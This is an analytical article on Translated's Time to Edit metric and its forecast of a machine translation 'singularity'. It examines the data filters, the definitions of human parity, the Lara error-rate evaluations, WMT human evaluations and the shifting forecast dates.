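# Translated's forecast of a translation singularity and human parity

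## Time to Edit and the trend announced in 2022

In 2022 Translated, a translation company in Rome, announced that professional translators needed less and less time to correct machine translation. By its measurements, the average had fallen almost linearly from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds in 2022. The company expected the average to reach 1 second per word within the decade. At that speed, it argued, a top professional would take no longer to check a machine's translation than a colleague's. Translated calls this point the language singularity. It also offered the trend as a measure of progress toward general AI, meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a human can.

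Translated timed post-editing, in which software produces a first version of a text and a human translator checks it against the original and corrects it. Translators do this in an editor that cuts the document into segments, mostly single sentences, and offers a suggestion for each. The suggestion comes from either a machine translation engine or a translation memory, a store of sentences people have translated before.

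Translated's chief executive, the computer scientist Marco Trombetti, founded the company in 1999 with the linguist Isabelle Andrieu, according to *Marco Trombetti*, a profile in the trade magazine MultiLingual. Many of Translated's translators work in Matecat, a web-based editor that the company developed with Fondazione Bruno Kessler, the University of Edinburgh and the Université du Maine. The European Union funded the project from November 2011 to October 2014, according to the project summary, *Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation* (2012). In *Post-editing MT*, a MultiLingual article from the project's early days, Translated wrote that Matecat stores, for every segment, the suggestions from the translation memory and the machine translation engine, the translator's final text, the word changes between the first suggestion and the final text, and the time taken,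 including any time the translator spends returning to the sentence later.

Trombetti showed the falling curve in June 2022 at an online conference held by the trade publisher Slator, where he also said that "we are still very far from the solution". In September he presented it in Orlando, as keynote speaker for the users and providers track at the conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas (AMTA). That track's proceedings, AMTA's *The 15th Conference of the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas* (2022), contain no paper by him. Translated published the written version in December, as a press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*, and a longer report on its website, *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*. Nearly all the public information about the method comes from the longer report.

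### How the measure works

Translated standardized its measure in 2011 under the name Time to Edit (TTE):

$$\text{TTE} = \frac{\text{seconds the translator spends on a segment}}{\text{number of source words in the segment}}$$

A translator who spends 20 seconds editing a 10-word sentence has a TTE of 2 seconds per word, or 1,800 words per hour. At 3.5 seconds per word, the translator would edit about 1,030 words per hour, so the announced fall from 3.5 to 2 seconds means roughly 75% more words edited per hour.

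Dividing by the number of words does not quite remove the effect of sentence length. In *Measuring User Productivity in Machine Translation Enhanced Computer Assisted Translation*, Federico, Cattelan and Trombetti (2012) timed 12 professionals using a commercial editor with suggestions from a translation memory and Google Translate. They fitted a line of about 3.6 seconds per word plus a fixed 4 seconds per segment for actions such as moving the mouse to the word that needs correcting. On that line, TTE is about 4.0 seconds per word for a 10-word sentence and 3.8 for a 20-word sentence. A drift toward longer sentences would therefore lower the average slightly, even with the same translators and machine translation engine.

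Researchers mostly judge machine translation with automatic scores, because they can rarely time thousands of translators at work. Edit distance counts the character or word changes needed to turn the machine's version into the final one. BLEU compares the machine's version with an existing human translation and gives a higher score for shared words and phrases. COMET, a newer score, uses a neural model to estimate how well the translation preserves the meaning.

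Translated objects that these scores measure text rather than the effort of repairing a bad translation. Suppose an engine writes "The valve is now safe to open" where the source means "not safe". Only one character out of 29 is wrong, so the edit distance is about 3%, which looks excellent. But the translator still has to notice the error, check the source and perhaps look at the rest of the manual. If that takes 21 seconds and the source sentence has seven words, the TTE is 3 seconds per word, which is poor.

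In a podcast interview with Slator (2022), Trombetti gave another example, in which two translations need no changes, but one is fluent and the other is so awkward that the translator takes much longer to approve it. Only a timing measure can detect this difference. The published trend cannot show it, however, because Translated excluded unedited sentences. Trombetti also said that BLEU worked well when machine output was poor, but is now too coarse and sometimes ranks a better model below a worse one.

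Outside evidence supports Translated's position on edit distance. Moran (2020), in *Evaluating MT based on translation speed*, cited a 2010 experiment in which the translator who made the most changes was also the fastest. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, used far more data, almost 24 million post-edited words, and found a correlation of −0.37 between speed and edit distance, where −1 would mean that more edits always go with slower work. The correlation weakened to −0.19 when Terribile also counted edits to translation-memory matches and repeated sentences.

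The case against BLEU and COMET is less complete. Translated correctly points out that these automatic scores don't account for differences in content, translators' competence and deadlines in real work. But this is an advantage for tracking a machine over many years, because TTE improves when translators get faster, whereas a score computed from text alone does not.

### The data and the filters

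The trend is based on a very large dataset for the field, with records of more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, whom Translated describes as the highest-performing in the world. The company chooses translators from a pool of more than 500,000 people, using a ranking system that weighs over 30 factors, such as subject expertise, past quality and punctuality. The texts range from literature to technical manuals and speech transcripts. Trombetti told Slator that some of the data came from outside translators who use Matecat for free, and that about 10,000 people had produced 90% of it. The sample is therefore less broad than if all 136,000 had contributed equally, though 10,000 working professionals is still a large group.

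Translators could choose their own machine translation engine. The data came at first from Google's statistical system (2015 to 2016), then from Google's neural system, and most recently from ModernMT, an adaptive system that Translated introduced in 2018. ModernMT learns from translators' corrections as they work, and almost all of Translated's translators came to prefer it.

Before drawing the curve, the company narrowed the data. It kept only:

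- completed jobs delivered at a high level of quality;
- sentences with a machine suggestion and no match in a translation memory;
- jobs into six target languages with plentiful data and good machine translation: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese.

From these it then removed:

- sentences that the translator did not edit;
- sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, as likely interruptions or unusually hard text;
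- adaptation between variants of one language, such as British to American English;
- jobs for large customers, whose customized engines and memories give much better times than average.

Translated does not state how many sentences remained after this selection, so the 2 billion figure may well describe the whole collection rather than the sample behind the curve. The six languages are also the easy ones, so a trend in them is not evidence about Finnish or Swahili.

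Some of the filters probably understate the improvement the company claims. Engines were weaker in 2015, so more sentences would have taken over 10 seconds per word, and dropping them lowers the early average more than the later one. The true fall may therefore have been steeper. The cut-off also makes the level of the curve somewhat arbitrary, because excluding sentences above 10 seconds per word gives a lower average than excluding those above 30, whatever the engine. Federico and colleagues had used the 30-second limit, and also excluded anything under half a second as accidental clicks.

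### A nearly straight line

Translated published the trend as a chart, and the numbers in circulation come mostly from journalists. The Next Web (2023) gave about 3.5 seconds per word for 2015 and 2 seconds for the time of the announcement. *The Great Gap*, by the trade journalist Andrew Warner, put the 2014 average at well over 3 seconds. Warner's earlier news item, *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, gave about 3 seconds for 2017 and just over 2 for 2022, and described the decline as a little more than a tenth of a second per year. That rate does not fit the other figures, because a drop from 3.5 to 2 seconds in seven years is a little over two tenths per year, and Warner's own endpoints give nearly the same.

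Another doubtful figure comes from the podcast, where Trombetti told Slator that the average had been 4.55 seconds per word "in 2007". Translated did not standardize the measure until 2011, the Matecat project began that November, and the engines Translated lists for the data go back only to 2015. The level is not absurd, given the roughly 4 seconds per word in the 2012 field test. But nobody has explained how a comparable figure could have been measured for 2007, and it may be a slip or a transcription error.

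The straightness of the line surprised the company, which had expected a visible drop each time a new kind of model arrived. Translated suggests that translators switched to the new engines when they felt like it, which spread each improvement over time. For the line as a whole it offers what it calls an initial hypothesis. Each further unit of quality costs exponentially more resources than the one before, and the resources have in fact grown exponentially. In symbols, if TTE falls with the logarithm of the resources *R*, and *R* grows at a constant rate *g*, then

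$$\text{TTE}(t) = a - b\,\ln R(t), \qquad R(t) = R_0 e^{gt} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{TTE}(t) = (a - b\ln R_0) - b\,g\,t,$$

which is a straight line in time. As evidence of the growth, Translated cites computing power that doubles every two years, a 6.2% yearly increase in the number of words translated, and a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of training algorithms between 2012 and 2019.

This explanation is reasonable, but it was fitted after the fact. The three growth rates are general ones, and the company does not show how much computing power or data went into the engines its translators used. A constant percentage decline could also fit the data. At about 8% a year, it would also go from 3.5 to 2 seconds in seven years. Halfway through, it would be at 2.65 seconds, compared with 2.75 for the straight line, a difference that is hard to see in a curve with some fluctuation. The two shapes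 only separate later, which makes it difficult to extend the curve into the future.

### Better engines, or faster people?

TTE depends on the translator and the editing tool as well as the machine translation engine, so it can fall even if the engine does not improve. Translated considers two other possible causes, changes in the Matecat editor and changes in the quality translators deliver, and calls both negligible.

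Translated says that any effect from changes to the editor, Matecat, is an order of magnitude smaller than a typical TTE, and that the time translators spend on perfect translations has stayed stable. If Matecat had become much quicker to use, that time should have dropped too. This is a good check on how long it takes to read, approve and move on to the next sentence, but it doesn't cover features that help only when there is something to fix, such as better term lookup. Still, Federico and colleagues estimated that the way a translator arranges and operates an editor can shift the time by about half a second per segment. For a 10-word sentence, that is 0.05 seconds per word, compared with a fall of 1.5 seconds per word. The editor would need to have changed a great deal to account for much of the trend.

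Translated reports that the number of errors per thousand words (EPT) in delivered translations did not change significantly over the period. This matters because Translated pays translators by the word, at a lower rate where the machine saves them time, which gives them a reason to hurry and to let a clumsy but acceptable sentence stand. If many did so, TTE would fall even if the engine had not improved. Trombetti told the Slator audience that someone who becomes 50% faster earns 25% more per hour, which works out to about a sixth less per word. Translated (2022) puts the average gain in translators' compensation at 25%.

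Stable EPT is relevant evidence against that worry, but it is weaker than it seems. The sample was filtered to include only jobs delivered at high quality, which partly guarantees that its quality stays stable. Translated reports about 50 errors per thousand words in raw machine output, about 10 after a first professional edits it and 5 after a second person reviews it. If EPT was measured after the second review, the first translators could have become hastier while the reviewers caught the extra errors. Translated does not specify the stage at which it measured EPT, and it published no yearly values.

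A more serious doubt, which the company has not answered, is that the translators themselves may have changed. People who post-edit every day for seven years get better at it, and those who are bad at it or hate it leave. A ranking system that rewards punctual delivery may also favor faster translators. Individual speeds differ enough for this to matter. In Terribile's data, the average speeds of the middle half of post-editors spanned a range of 616 words per hour. Translated's seven-year trend, converted to the same unit, is a rise of about 770 words per hour. The comparison is rough because the data come from two different companies, but a moderate shift in who does the work could produce a noticeable part of the trend. Following the same translators from year to year would test this. Translated has the records to do so but did not report such an analysis.

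The content in the sample could also have changed. Results differ among the six languages too. In an early experiment, Translated offered translators a choice between translating 1,000 words from scratch and post-editing the same text, and raised the number of words it would pay for until more than three quarters chose post-editing. According to MultiLingual, paying for about 730 words was enough for English to French or Italian, but English to German took 1,100, more than the full price. Engines have improved since, but if the share of German in the sample shrank over the years, that alone would lower the average. Translated pooled the languages and did not publish the share of each.

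Kirti Vashee, a company author, concedes part of this in *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters*, published on the site of Imminent, Translated's research center. Vashee writes that the gains depend heavily on ModernMT's ability to learn from corrections, and also on the operational efficiency of Translated's whole production system. The second point is hard to reconcile with a curve that measures only machine translation.

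Even so, better engines are the most likely cause of most of the fall in Time to Edit, though their exact share is unknown. Neural engines replaced statistical ones during these years, and in the 2012 field test, adding suggestions from an older engine to a translation memory had already cut translators' time by 27% on average.

### Post-editing speed at another company

The best outside comparison is Terribile's study of records from another agency, TranslateMedia, from January 2019 to mid-June 2021. The records cover 879 linguists working in 11 language pairs. They include about 66 million words translated by humans without a machine draft and almost 24 million post-edited words. The agency's editing software automatically logged words per hour and deleted any stretch of more than two minutes without activity. As at Translated, the engine was neural and adapted to corrections, and the work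 was for paying clients.

Post-editing was 66% faster than unaided translation on average, but results varied widely by language pair. It was 130% faster from English to French but 7% slower from English to Swedish, even with more than a million post-edited words in the Swedish pair. From English to Polish, the plain average showed post-editing to be 18% faster. After Terribile excluded extreme values, including an impossible 9,721 words per hour, post-editing was 4% slower, and that held for 89% of the jobs.

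The middle half of TranslateMedia's post-editing jobs ran at 530 to 1,440 words per hour, or 6.8 to 2.5 seconds per word. Translated's average of 2 seconds is faster than that whole range, and faster than the corresponding range for every language pair in the study that leads into one of Translated's six languages. Some of the gap may be real, since Translated picks its translators carefully and most of TranslateMedia's post-edited texts were marketing copy. Some of it surely comes from the 10-second limit. Because the 2-second figure depends on Translated's translators, texts and filters, other agencies should not expect the same result.

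The study also found that second reviewers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, although the agency set the same standard and paid the same rate for both. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have been better, or that some reviewers took post-editing less seriously and checked it less carefully. The data could not distinguish between these explanations, and Translated's curve could likewise reflect either better translations or less careful checking. More recent work, such as *QE4PE* (2025), also treats machine translation quality as one of many influences on post-editing speed.

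Terribile's figures pool two and a half years of data, so they cannot confirm or refute the decline. Only Translated can supply yearly averages, and it appears never to have released them, the underlying records or any breakdown by language. The company's later explainer, *Time to Edit (TTE)*, recommends the measure as an industry-wide benchmark but contains no measured values.

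## What counts as human parity

Translated has described the language singularity in four ways, and a machine could reach it by one description while falling well short by another.

The 2022 report defines parity as the point when top professionals spend as much time checking a machine's translation as they spend checking a colleague's translation that needs no changes. On the podcast that December, Trombetti told Slator that parity comes when a professional takes less time to edit a machine's translation than to edit another professional's. The podcast definition is probably easier to meet, even though it requires less time rather than equal time, because colleagues make mistakes. A machine's translation could contain a few errors and still be quicker to fix than a typical colleague's, but it could contain almost none under the report's definition.

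Translated's forecast counts machine translation as reaching human parity when the average time to edit (TTE) falls to one second per word. Trombetti said that a translator who only has to approve a perfect translation takes about one second per word, or 10 seconds for a sentence. Warner describes that second as the time to read a word, decide that it fits and move on.

Trombetti also described a longer definition that Translated uses internally to avoid fooling itself. The translation must have fewer than five minor errors per thousand words, arrive within 500 milliseconds and cost no more than a thousandth of what a human would charge. Wooten's *Human Translation Skills Needed Today and After the Singularity* traces this definition to Trombetti's appearance at the AMTA conference that September. The error limit is the level Translated expects from a professional and a reviewer working together.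 The cost limit rules out systems that nobody would buy, such as a huge model that translates very well at ten times the human price.

Ordinary engines already met the cost limit in 2022, but the error limit was harder to meet. Trombetti put machine translation at tens of dollars per megabyte of text and human translation at 10 to 20 cents per word. A megabyte of English holds roughly 170,000 words, so a human translation of it would cost at least $17,000, or about a thousand times as much.

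In 2024 Translated began to use the error rate of the top 1% of its translators as its yardstick for human parity. Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, about the company's translation system built on a large language model, includes this yardstick on a chart of progress toward the language singularity. The chart also shows the median professional, whom a machine would pass much sooner.

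### Why the published trend cannot reach one second

The one-second target comes from sentences that need no editing. Translated excluded such sentences from its published trend because, it said, they provide no information about time to edit (TTE), so the trend and the target are based on different sentences.

Suppose a share *p* of sentences needs no edit and takes 1 second per word to approve, while the rest take *E* seconds per word. If all sentences are equally long, then

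$$\text{TTE}_{\text{all}} = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\,E, \qquad \text{TTE}_{\text{published}} = E.$$

The published average leaves out sentences that need no edit, so it can miss improvements in the engine. For example, if 40 of 100 sentences need no edit and take 1 second per word, while the other 60 take 2 seconds per word, the average over all of them is 1.6 seconds, but the published average is 2.0. If the engine improves until 70 sentences need no edit and the other 30 still take 2 seconds per word, the full average falls to 1.3, but the published average stays at 2.0.

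For the published average to reach one second, translators would have to find and fix errors as fast as they approve sentences without any. That is hard to imagine, since they have to read the sentence in both cases. A perfect engine would leave no sentences in the series. Better engines could even raise the published average if they got the easy sentences right and left translators with the hard ones.

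This mismatch probably makes Translated's progress look smaller than it was. The share of sentences that need no edit has presumably grown since 2015, so the average over all sentences may have fallen faster than the curve, and may be closer to one second than the published figure of 2 is. But Translated has not published that share, so nobody can calculate when the full average would reach one second.

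Even the full average would never quite reach 1 second per word. If 95% of sentences were perfect and the rest took 2 seconds per word, it would be 1.05 seconds. Whether that counts as parity depends on the margin allowed, which Translated never set.

One second per word is a realistic figure for checking, though. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers for the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) took a median of about 0.95 seconds per source word across 14 language pairs. They marked errors and scored the translations but did not correct them.

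The times, however, ranged from 0.3 seconds for English–Ukrainian to 1.5 for English–Russian, even though the reviewers for both pairs came from the same paid platform. Checking speed clearly depends on who is checking and how carefully. A fixed threshold is therefore a poor substitute for Translated's original comparison, in which the same professionals would check both a machine's work and a colleague's. The 2022 report does not include this comparison.

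### Errors per thousand words and the first Lara evaluation

The number of errors per thousand words (EPT) does not depend on how fast translators work. Reviewers mark faults such as grammatical mistakes, mistranslations and omissions, so the count still depends on how strict they are and how hard the text is.

Translated launched Lara on November 4, 2024, and supported it with two evaluations. The first compared Lara with Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received five example translations in its prompt. Each system translated 300 English sentences from active projects in tourism, finance and technology into nine languages, producing 2,700 translations each. Three professional native speakers judged each translation without knowing which system had produced it or what the other two had decided. A system scored a point when at least two of the three found the translation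 suitable for professional use.

Lara scored 65%, and its rivals scored between 54% and 58%. This is good evidence that Lara was the best of the four on that kind of text, but not that it reached human parity, because the comparison included no human translations. Reviewers rejected about a third of Lara's sentences, but human translators would probably not have scored 100% either, because professionals often disagree about what is acceptable.

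The second evaluation did include people. Median translators and translators from the top 1% of Translated's network worked without machine translation on the same texts as Lara, and a separate group of professionals marked the errors without knowing who or what had produced each version. Sold, in *Translator aims for singularity*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives the results:

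| Translation | Errors per thousand words |
|---|---|
| Earlier machine translation | 11 |
| Average professional | 4.6 |
| Lara | 2.5 |
| Best professionals | 1 |

Sold attributes the figure of 11 to Lara "last year", but it more likely belongs to the "typical machine translation system" on Translated's chart. Translated's launch announcement, *The Power of Languages* (2024), gives Lara's figure as 2.4 rather than 2.5.

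On these figures, Lara made about half as many errors as the average professional and more than twice as many as the best. But the texts were all user-generated content (chats, reviews and product descriptions), so the result doesn't carry over to contracts or manuals. Translated also doesn't state how many words the reviewers checked, and a small sample gives an imprecise measure of such low error rates. In a sample of 10,000 words, 2.5 errors per thousand is only 25 errors, so with sampling error the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.5 per thousand.

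Taken at face value, 2.5 is well under the limit of five in Trombetti's internal definition. If Lara also met the limits on speed and cost, Translated could have declared the singularity on launch day. Instead, it still described the singularity as a future event and measured the remaining distance to the top 1%, a harder target.

There are two reasons to doubt that Lara met the old limit. Trombetti's limit was for minor errors, but Translated did not separate minor from major errors in Lara's score. The company's baselines also changed. In 2022 it reported about 50 errors for raw machine output and 10 after review by a top translator, while in 2024 it reported 11 for typical engines and 4.6 for an average translator. Typical engines can hardly have improved that much in two years, and an average translator is unlikely to make half as many errors as a top one, so the 2024 texts were probably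 easier or the reviewers more lenient.

If the whole difference between the baselines came from easier texts or more lenient counting, Lara's 2.5 errors would correspond to roughly 5.4 on the 2022 scale using the human figures, or 11 using the machine figures, both above five. Because the error counts may not be comparable, the fall from 50 to 11 to 2.5 can't be treated as a trend.

### The 2018 dispute over Chinese–English news

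In 2018, four years before Translated's forecast, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. By their definition, which Warner quotes, a machine achieves parity if the scores people give its translations of a test set show no statistically significant difference from the scores they give human translations of the same set. The machine can still make mistakes, as people do. A small test is also easier to pass than a large one, because a real difference in quality may not be statistically significant in a small sample.

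Two groups challenged the result that year. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had reviewers compare human and machine translations, first as isolated sentences and then as whole documents. Warner reports that reviewers preferred the machine translation 50% of the time for sentences but 37% for documents. A sentence can look fine by itself and still use the wrong pronoun or translate a name differently from the previous paragraph.

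In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues objected to the source texts because some of the Chinese articles were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. The advantage of human translators was clearer on articles originally written in Chinese.

WMT now applies both lessons. Its 2025 evaluation used whole documents, or long extracts from them, and every source text was originally written in the source language. Translated's 65% for Lara, by contrast, is a score for single sentences.

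Christopher Kurz, head of translation management at the German company ENERCON, raised another objection in Warner's article. Clients expect human translators to follow a style guide, and he argued that machines should face the same standards. None of Translated's four tests covers this. WMT began to cover it in 2026, when each document came with an instruction and reviewers could see whether the system had followed it.

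### Human evaluations in 2025 and 2026

For WMT25, the organizers chose news, speech and social media texts for their difficulty. Translation agencies supplied human translations for 15 language pairs, and reviewers evaluated them alongside the machine translations. Reviewers marked minor and major errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100, except for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, where the organizers calculated the score from the errors alone.

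Human translation finished in the top group in only six of the 15 pairs. It won outright from English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and from Japanese into Chinese, and it tied with two machines for English–Korean. In the other nine pairs, at least one machine scored significantly higher than the human translators. The most successful system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or beat them in 10 pairs. The scores for some of the pairs were:

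| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

Each row had its own reviewers, so the scores are comparable only within a row. A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) placed human translation in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs. The languages and texts differed between the two years, so the drop does not measure a year's progress.

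The human translators at WMT were professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues point out that the translations don't necessarily get the revision that a sworn or published translation would. The comparison is therefore closer to Translated's median professional than to its top 1%. Reviewers also disagreed a good deal. When several people scored the same English–Chinese passages, their scores had a correlation of only 0.23.

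For English–Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-reviewed 40 documents and found that the official reviewers had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong. The human translation did better in this second review and had more strikingly idiomatic passages than Gemini's, but Gemini still came out clearly ahead overall.

Parity also means little when both the machine and human translations score poorly. For Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya with little training data, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6. Gemini had at least reached parity by Microsoft's definition, but the machine translations were largely unusable, and several systems often answered in Swahili. The low human score is also a reason to doubt the test.

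Speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because the systems mostly worked from automatic transcripts with recognition errors. For Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction. The high fiction scores need some caution because the English source was a single amateur story that the organizers had not selected for difficulty, and reviewers looking for errors may not notice when a translation loses the author's voice.

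*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the human scores released for WMT26, held in Budapest in October 2026. People's translations from scratch ranked first overall. Human post-editing ranked eighth, behind six machine systems, when every passage counted equally, but second when every document counted equally. Each speech document was a single passage, while a software document could have dozens, so counting by document gives speech much more weight.

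This overall ranking is only a rough guide, because the systems were scored on different passages and only six of the 16 language pairs analysed had human translations. Kanojia and colleagues' own entry, which a program assembled from the output of seven models, allows a slightly better comparison. It scored 5.7 points below human translation from scratch on the passages they shared, and an average of 5.9 points below six of the strongest machine systems. The two figures cover different sets of language pairs, but they suggest that the best machines and ordinary professional translators are now close to level overall.

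Machines and human translators do not seem level on every kind of text. Human translations from scratch scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else, so the translators did almost as well on speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots, which were mainly speech and social media posts. The language pairs again differ, but machines probably do better than humans on plain text and worse when the translator has to use audio or images.

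Automatic scoring cannot settle the question of human parity. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) had a language model judge the same competition. It gave human post-editing the best average rank, 1.3, but placed human translation from scratch mid-table, at 13.3. The researchers suggested that the model might be penalizing the freer choices people make when translating from scratch. The human reviewers preferred translation from scratch, which supports that explanation.

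The choice of test set also matters. Kocmi, Berard and colleagues (2026) say in *North Small Translate* that the top systems have mostly "solved" WMT24++, an older set covering 55 languages and dialects, and that it is much easier than WMT26.

These competitions only partly cover Translated's six target languages. At WMT25, Czech–German was the only pair that both translated into one of those languages and included a human translation for comparison. The machine translations were easily better than the human one. WMT26 added human translations for English–German.

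Results can be quite different in commercial work. Haemmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, had reviewers score 317 English–German passages from real localization jobs, in which companies adapt their products and texts for another market. The human post-edited version beat the raw machine translation 61% of the time and lost 14%. But the sample included only passages that had a human post-edit, so it may exaggerate how often machine translation needs one.

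## How the expected date moved

Translated estimated its first date by extending the editing-time curve until it reached one second per word. A calculation from the two reported points, 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022, shows how much the date depends on the shape of the curve.

### What the 2022 figures could predict

At least three simple curves pass through both points. With *t* as the number of years since 2015, they are:

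$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{straight line:}\quad & 3.5 - 0.214\,t\\
\text{constant percentage decline:}\quad & 3.5\,e^{-0.080\,t}\\
\text{leveling off at one second:}\quad & 1 + 2.5\,e^{-0.131\,t}
\end{aligned}
$$

On the straight line, TTE falls by the same amount every year. On the second curve it falls by the same percentage, about 7.7%. On the third, only the part above one second shrinks, by about 12% a year. In seconds per word, they give:

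| Curve | 2018 | 2025 | 2030 | Reaches one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.86 | 1.36 | 0.29 | about 2027 |
| Constant percentage decline | 2.75 | 1.57 | 1.06 | about 2031 |
| Leveling off at one second | 2.69 | 1.68 | 1.35 | never; within 0.1 second in about 2040 |

The straight line reaches zero in 2031, which would mean translators were checking text without reading it, so the decline has to slow at some point. The third curve best matches what the measure means, at least for an average over all sentences, because better engines should bring that average close to one second but not below it.

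Between 2015 and 2022 the three curves are never more than about 0.17 seconds apart. Averages over millions of edits have far less random error than that, but a change in the mix of translators, languages or texts could easily move them by that much. Even if the straight line fitted best up to 2022, the trend could have changed afterward. By 2025 the curves are far enough apart for new data to distinguish them more clearly.

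*The path to signularity is not linear*, a blog post by the localization company Logrus Global, makes a similar objection to the chart Trombetti showed at a Slator conference. It argues that many curves fit the same data and that a slowing one is the most likely, because each halving of an AI system's error rate takes exponentially more resources. The company had fine-tuned two translation models, one about 600 times larger than the other by its count. The larger model scored 0.60 on hLEPOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation, and the smaller one scored 0.49.

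Two models are too few to establish the shape of a curve. Translated's explanation of the straight line allowed for each gain needing more computing power and data, so the objection holds only if these stop growing fast enough or stop helping. Still, Logrus Global was right that the chart could not settle the matter.

### From 2028 to 2025

Translated and Trombetti have since given several dates, and the target has changed along with them:

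| Time of forecast | Expected date | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2028 | Straight line reaches one second per word |
| December 2022 to January 2023 | Within several years; before 2030 | One second per word, for ten languages |
| November 2024 | 2025 | Checking the machine takes top professionals no longer than checking a colleague |
| Probably before 2026 | 2026 | Quality of the top 1% of professionals in the most used language pairs |
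| December 2025 | Early 2030s | A translation requires no correction |
| About August 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | AI-assisted translation equals top translators working alone, in all major language pairs |

The 2028 date comes from Logrus Global's description of the chart at the Slator conference. In the December 2022 report, Translated said only that it expected the average to reach one second "within the next several years" if it kept falling as it had since 2014, and that the exact date might vary.

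Trombetti gave a more specific forecast in a January 2023 interview with The Next Web (TNW). According to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), he expected machines to reach the milestone within the decade for the top ten languages and text of average complexity. He said they had already reached it in a few languages and some specific domains, but might never reach it in some rare ones. TNW put the date about five years away at the current rate, around the start of 2028.

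These limits make the forecast much more modest than the word "singularity" suggests. Even so, its ten languages go beyond the evidence, since the curve included only six target languages. TNW reported that the company's researchers had also expected progress to slow as they neared the goal, and were surprised that it hadn't. The end of the decade was about three years later than the date the straight line gave. With a mild slowdown, the company would still have met that deadline, but with a constant percentage decline it would have just missed it.

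In November 2024 Translated moved the date forward. Its launch press release, *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024), put the language singularity in 2025, when the company planned to release a more powerful version of Lara. Sold quotes Trombetti in Il Sole 24 Ore promising human performance and one second per word "next year".

If the average had followed the straight line, it would still have been about 1.4 seconds in 2025, so this forecast required a faster fall than the company had reported. Trombetti supported the forecast with error counts instead, which he presented as a sequence of 11 errors per thousand words the year before, 2.5 at the time, and human performance next. But the figure of 11 probably came from a typical engine rather than an earlier version of Lara, so he had only one measurement of a new system, which is not enough to show a trend.

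Translated also planned to use 20 million GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) in 2025, up from the 1.2 million it had used to train Lara. That is about four doublings, or eight years of growth at the rate Translated cited in 2022, one doubling every two years. The planned increase may explain why the company was confident in its forecast, though its announcements of later Lara models do not give a comparable figure.

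### The curve flattens

The singularity was expected in 2025. In July of that year, on the Localization Today podcast episode *Translated’s DVPS* (2025), Trombetti called Lara great technology but said that making progress again in three years would require solving other problems. DVPS is a research project on AI that learns from images, sound and sensor data as well as text. Translated coordinates the project, which has 29 million euros in European Union funding.

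That November the company introduced Lara Think, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before giving a translation. Translated's *Toward Universal Understanding* (2025) describes it as "approaching single-pass human translation quality" for user-generated content in the most widely spoken languages. "Single-pass" presumably means one translator's work without review by a second person.

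Translated claimed only to be approaching the quality of a single translator, which is hard to square with the 2024 figures. On the same kind of text, Lara had supposedly already made about half as many errors as an average professional. Translated said that Lara Think cut errors by another 50 to 60% compared with its baseline model. If that reduction applied to the 2.4 errors per thousand words reported for the first Lara, about 1.0 to 1.2 would remain, practically level with the best professionals. The company had probably changed the texts, the way it counted errors or the human standard in between.

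Lara Think would also have failed Trombetti's longer definition of parity, which requires translation within 500 milliseconds at a thousandth of the human price. It delivered translations in under 10 seconds and cost about as much as professional translation.

Translated gives another date on Lara's product page, *The world's most reliable AI translator*, where it expects the new Lara model to match the top 1% of professional translators "by 2026" in the most widely used language pairs. The forecast is undated, but its wording suggests it was written before 2026 began. It was still on the page after July 2026, alongside results for Lara 3.

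Trombetti spoke on December 4, 2025, at ai-PULSE, an AI conference in Paris organized by the cloud company Scaleway. According to Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, he showed that progress in machine translation had slowed for the first time since 2010. The editing-time curve had flattened after years of steady decline, which pushed the projected date into the early 2030s. Trombetti blamed the design of current language models rather than a lack of data or computing power. Later that month, Translated's *Translation and the Limits of Today’s AI* (2025) repeated that improvements were slowing but gave no date.

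Neither account gives the editing times, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the average stopped near 1.4 seconds or near 1.8, or when the slowdown began. The reference to 2010 is odd because Translated did not standardize the measure until 2011.

"Flattened" must mean a slower decline, because a completely flat curve would never reach one second. If the average was between 1.4 and 2 seconds at the end of 2025, reaching one second between 2031 and 2033 would require a fall of roughly 0.06 to 0.2 seconds per year, compared with 0.21 before. The constant percentage decline also reaches one second in the early 2030s, though this may be a coincidence.

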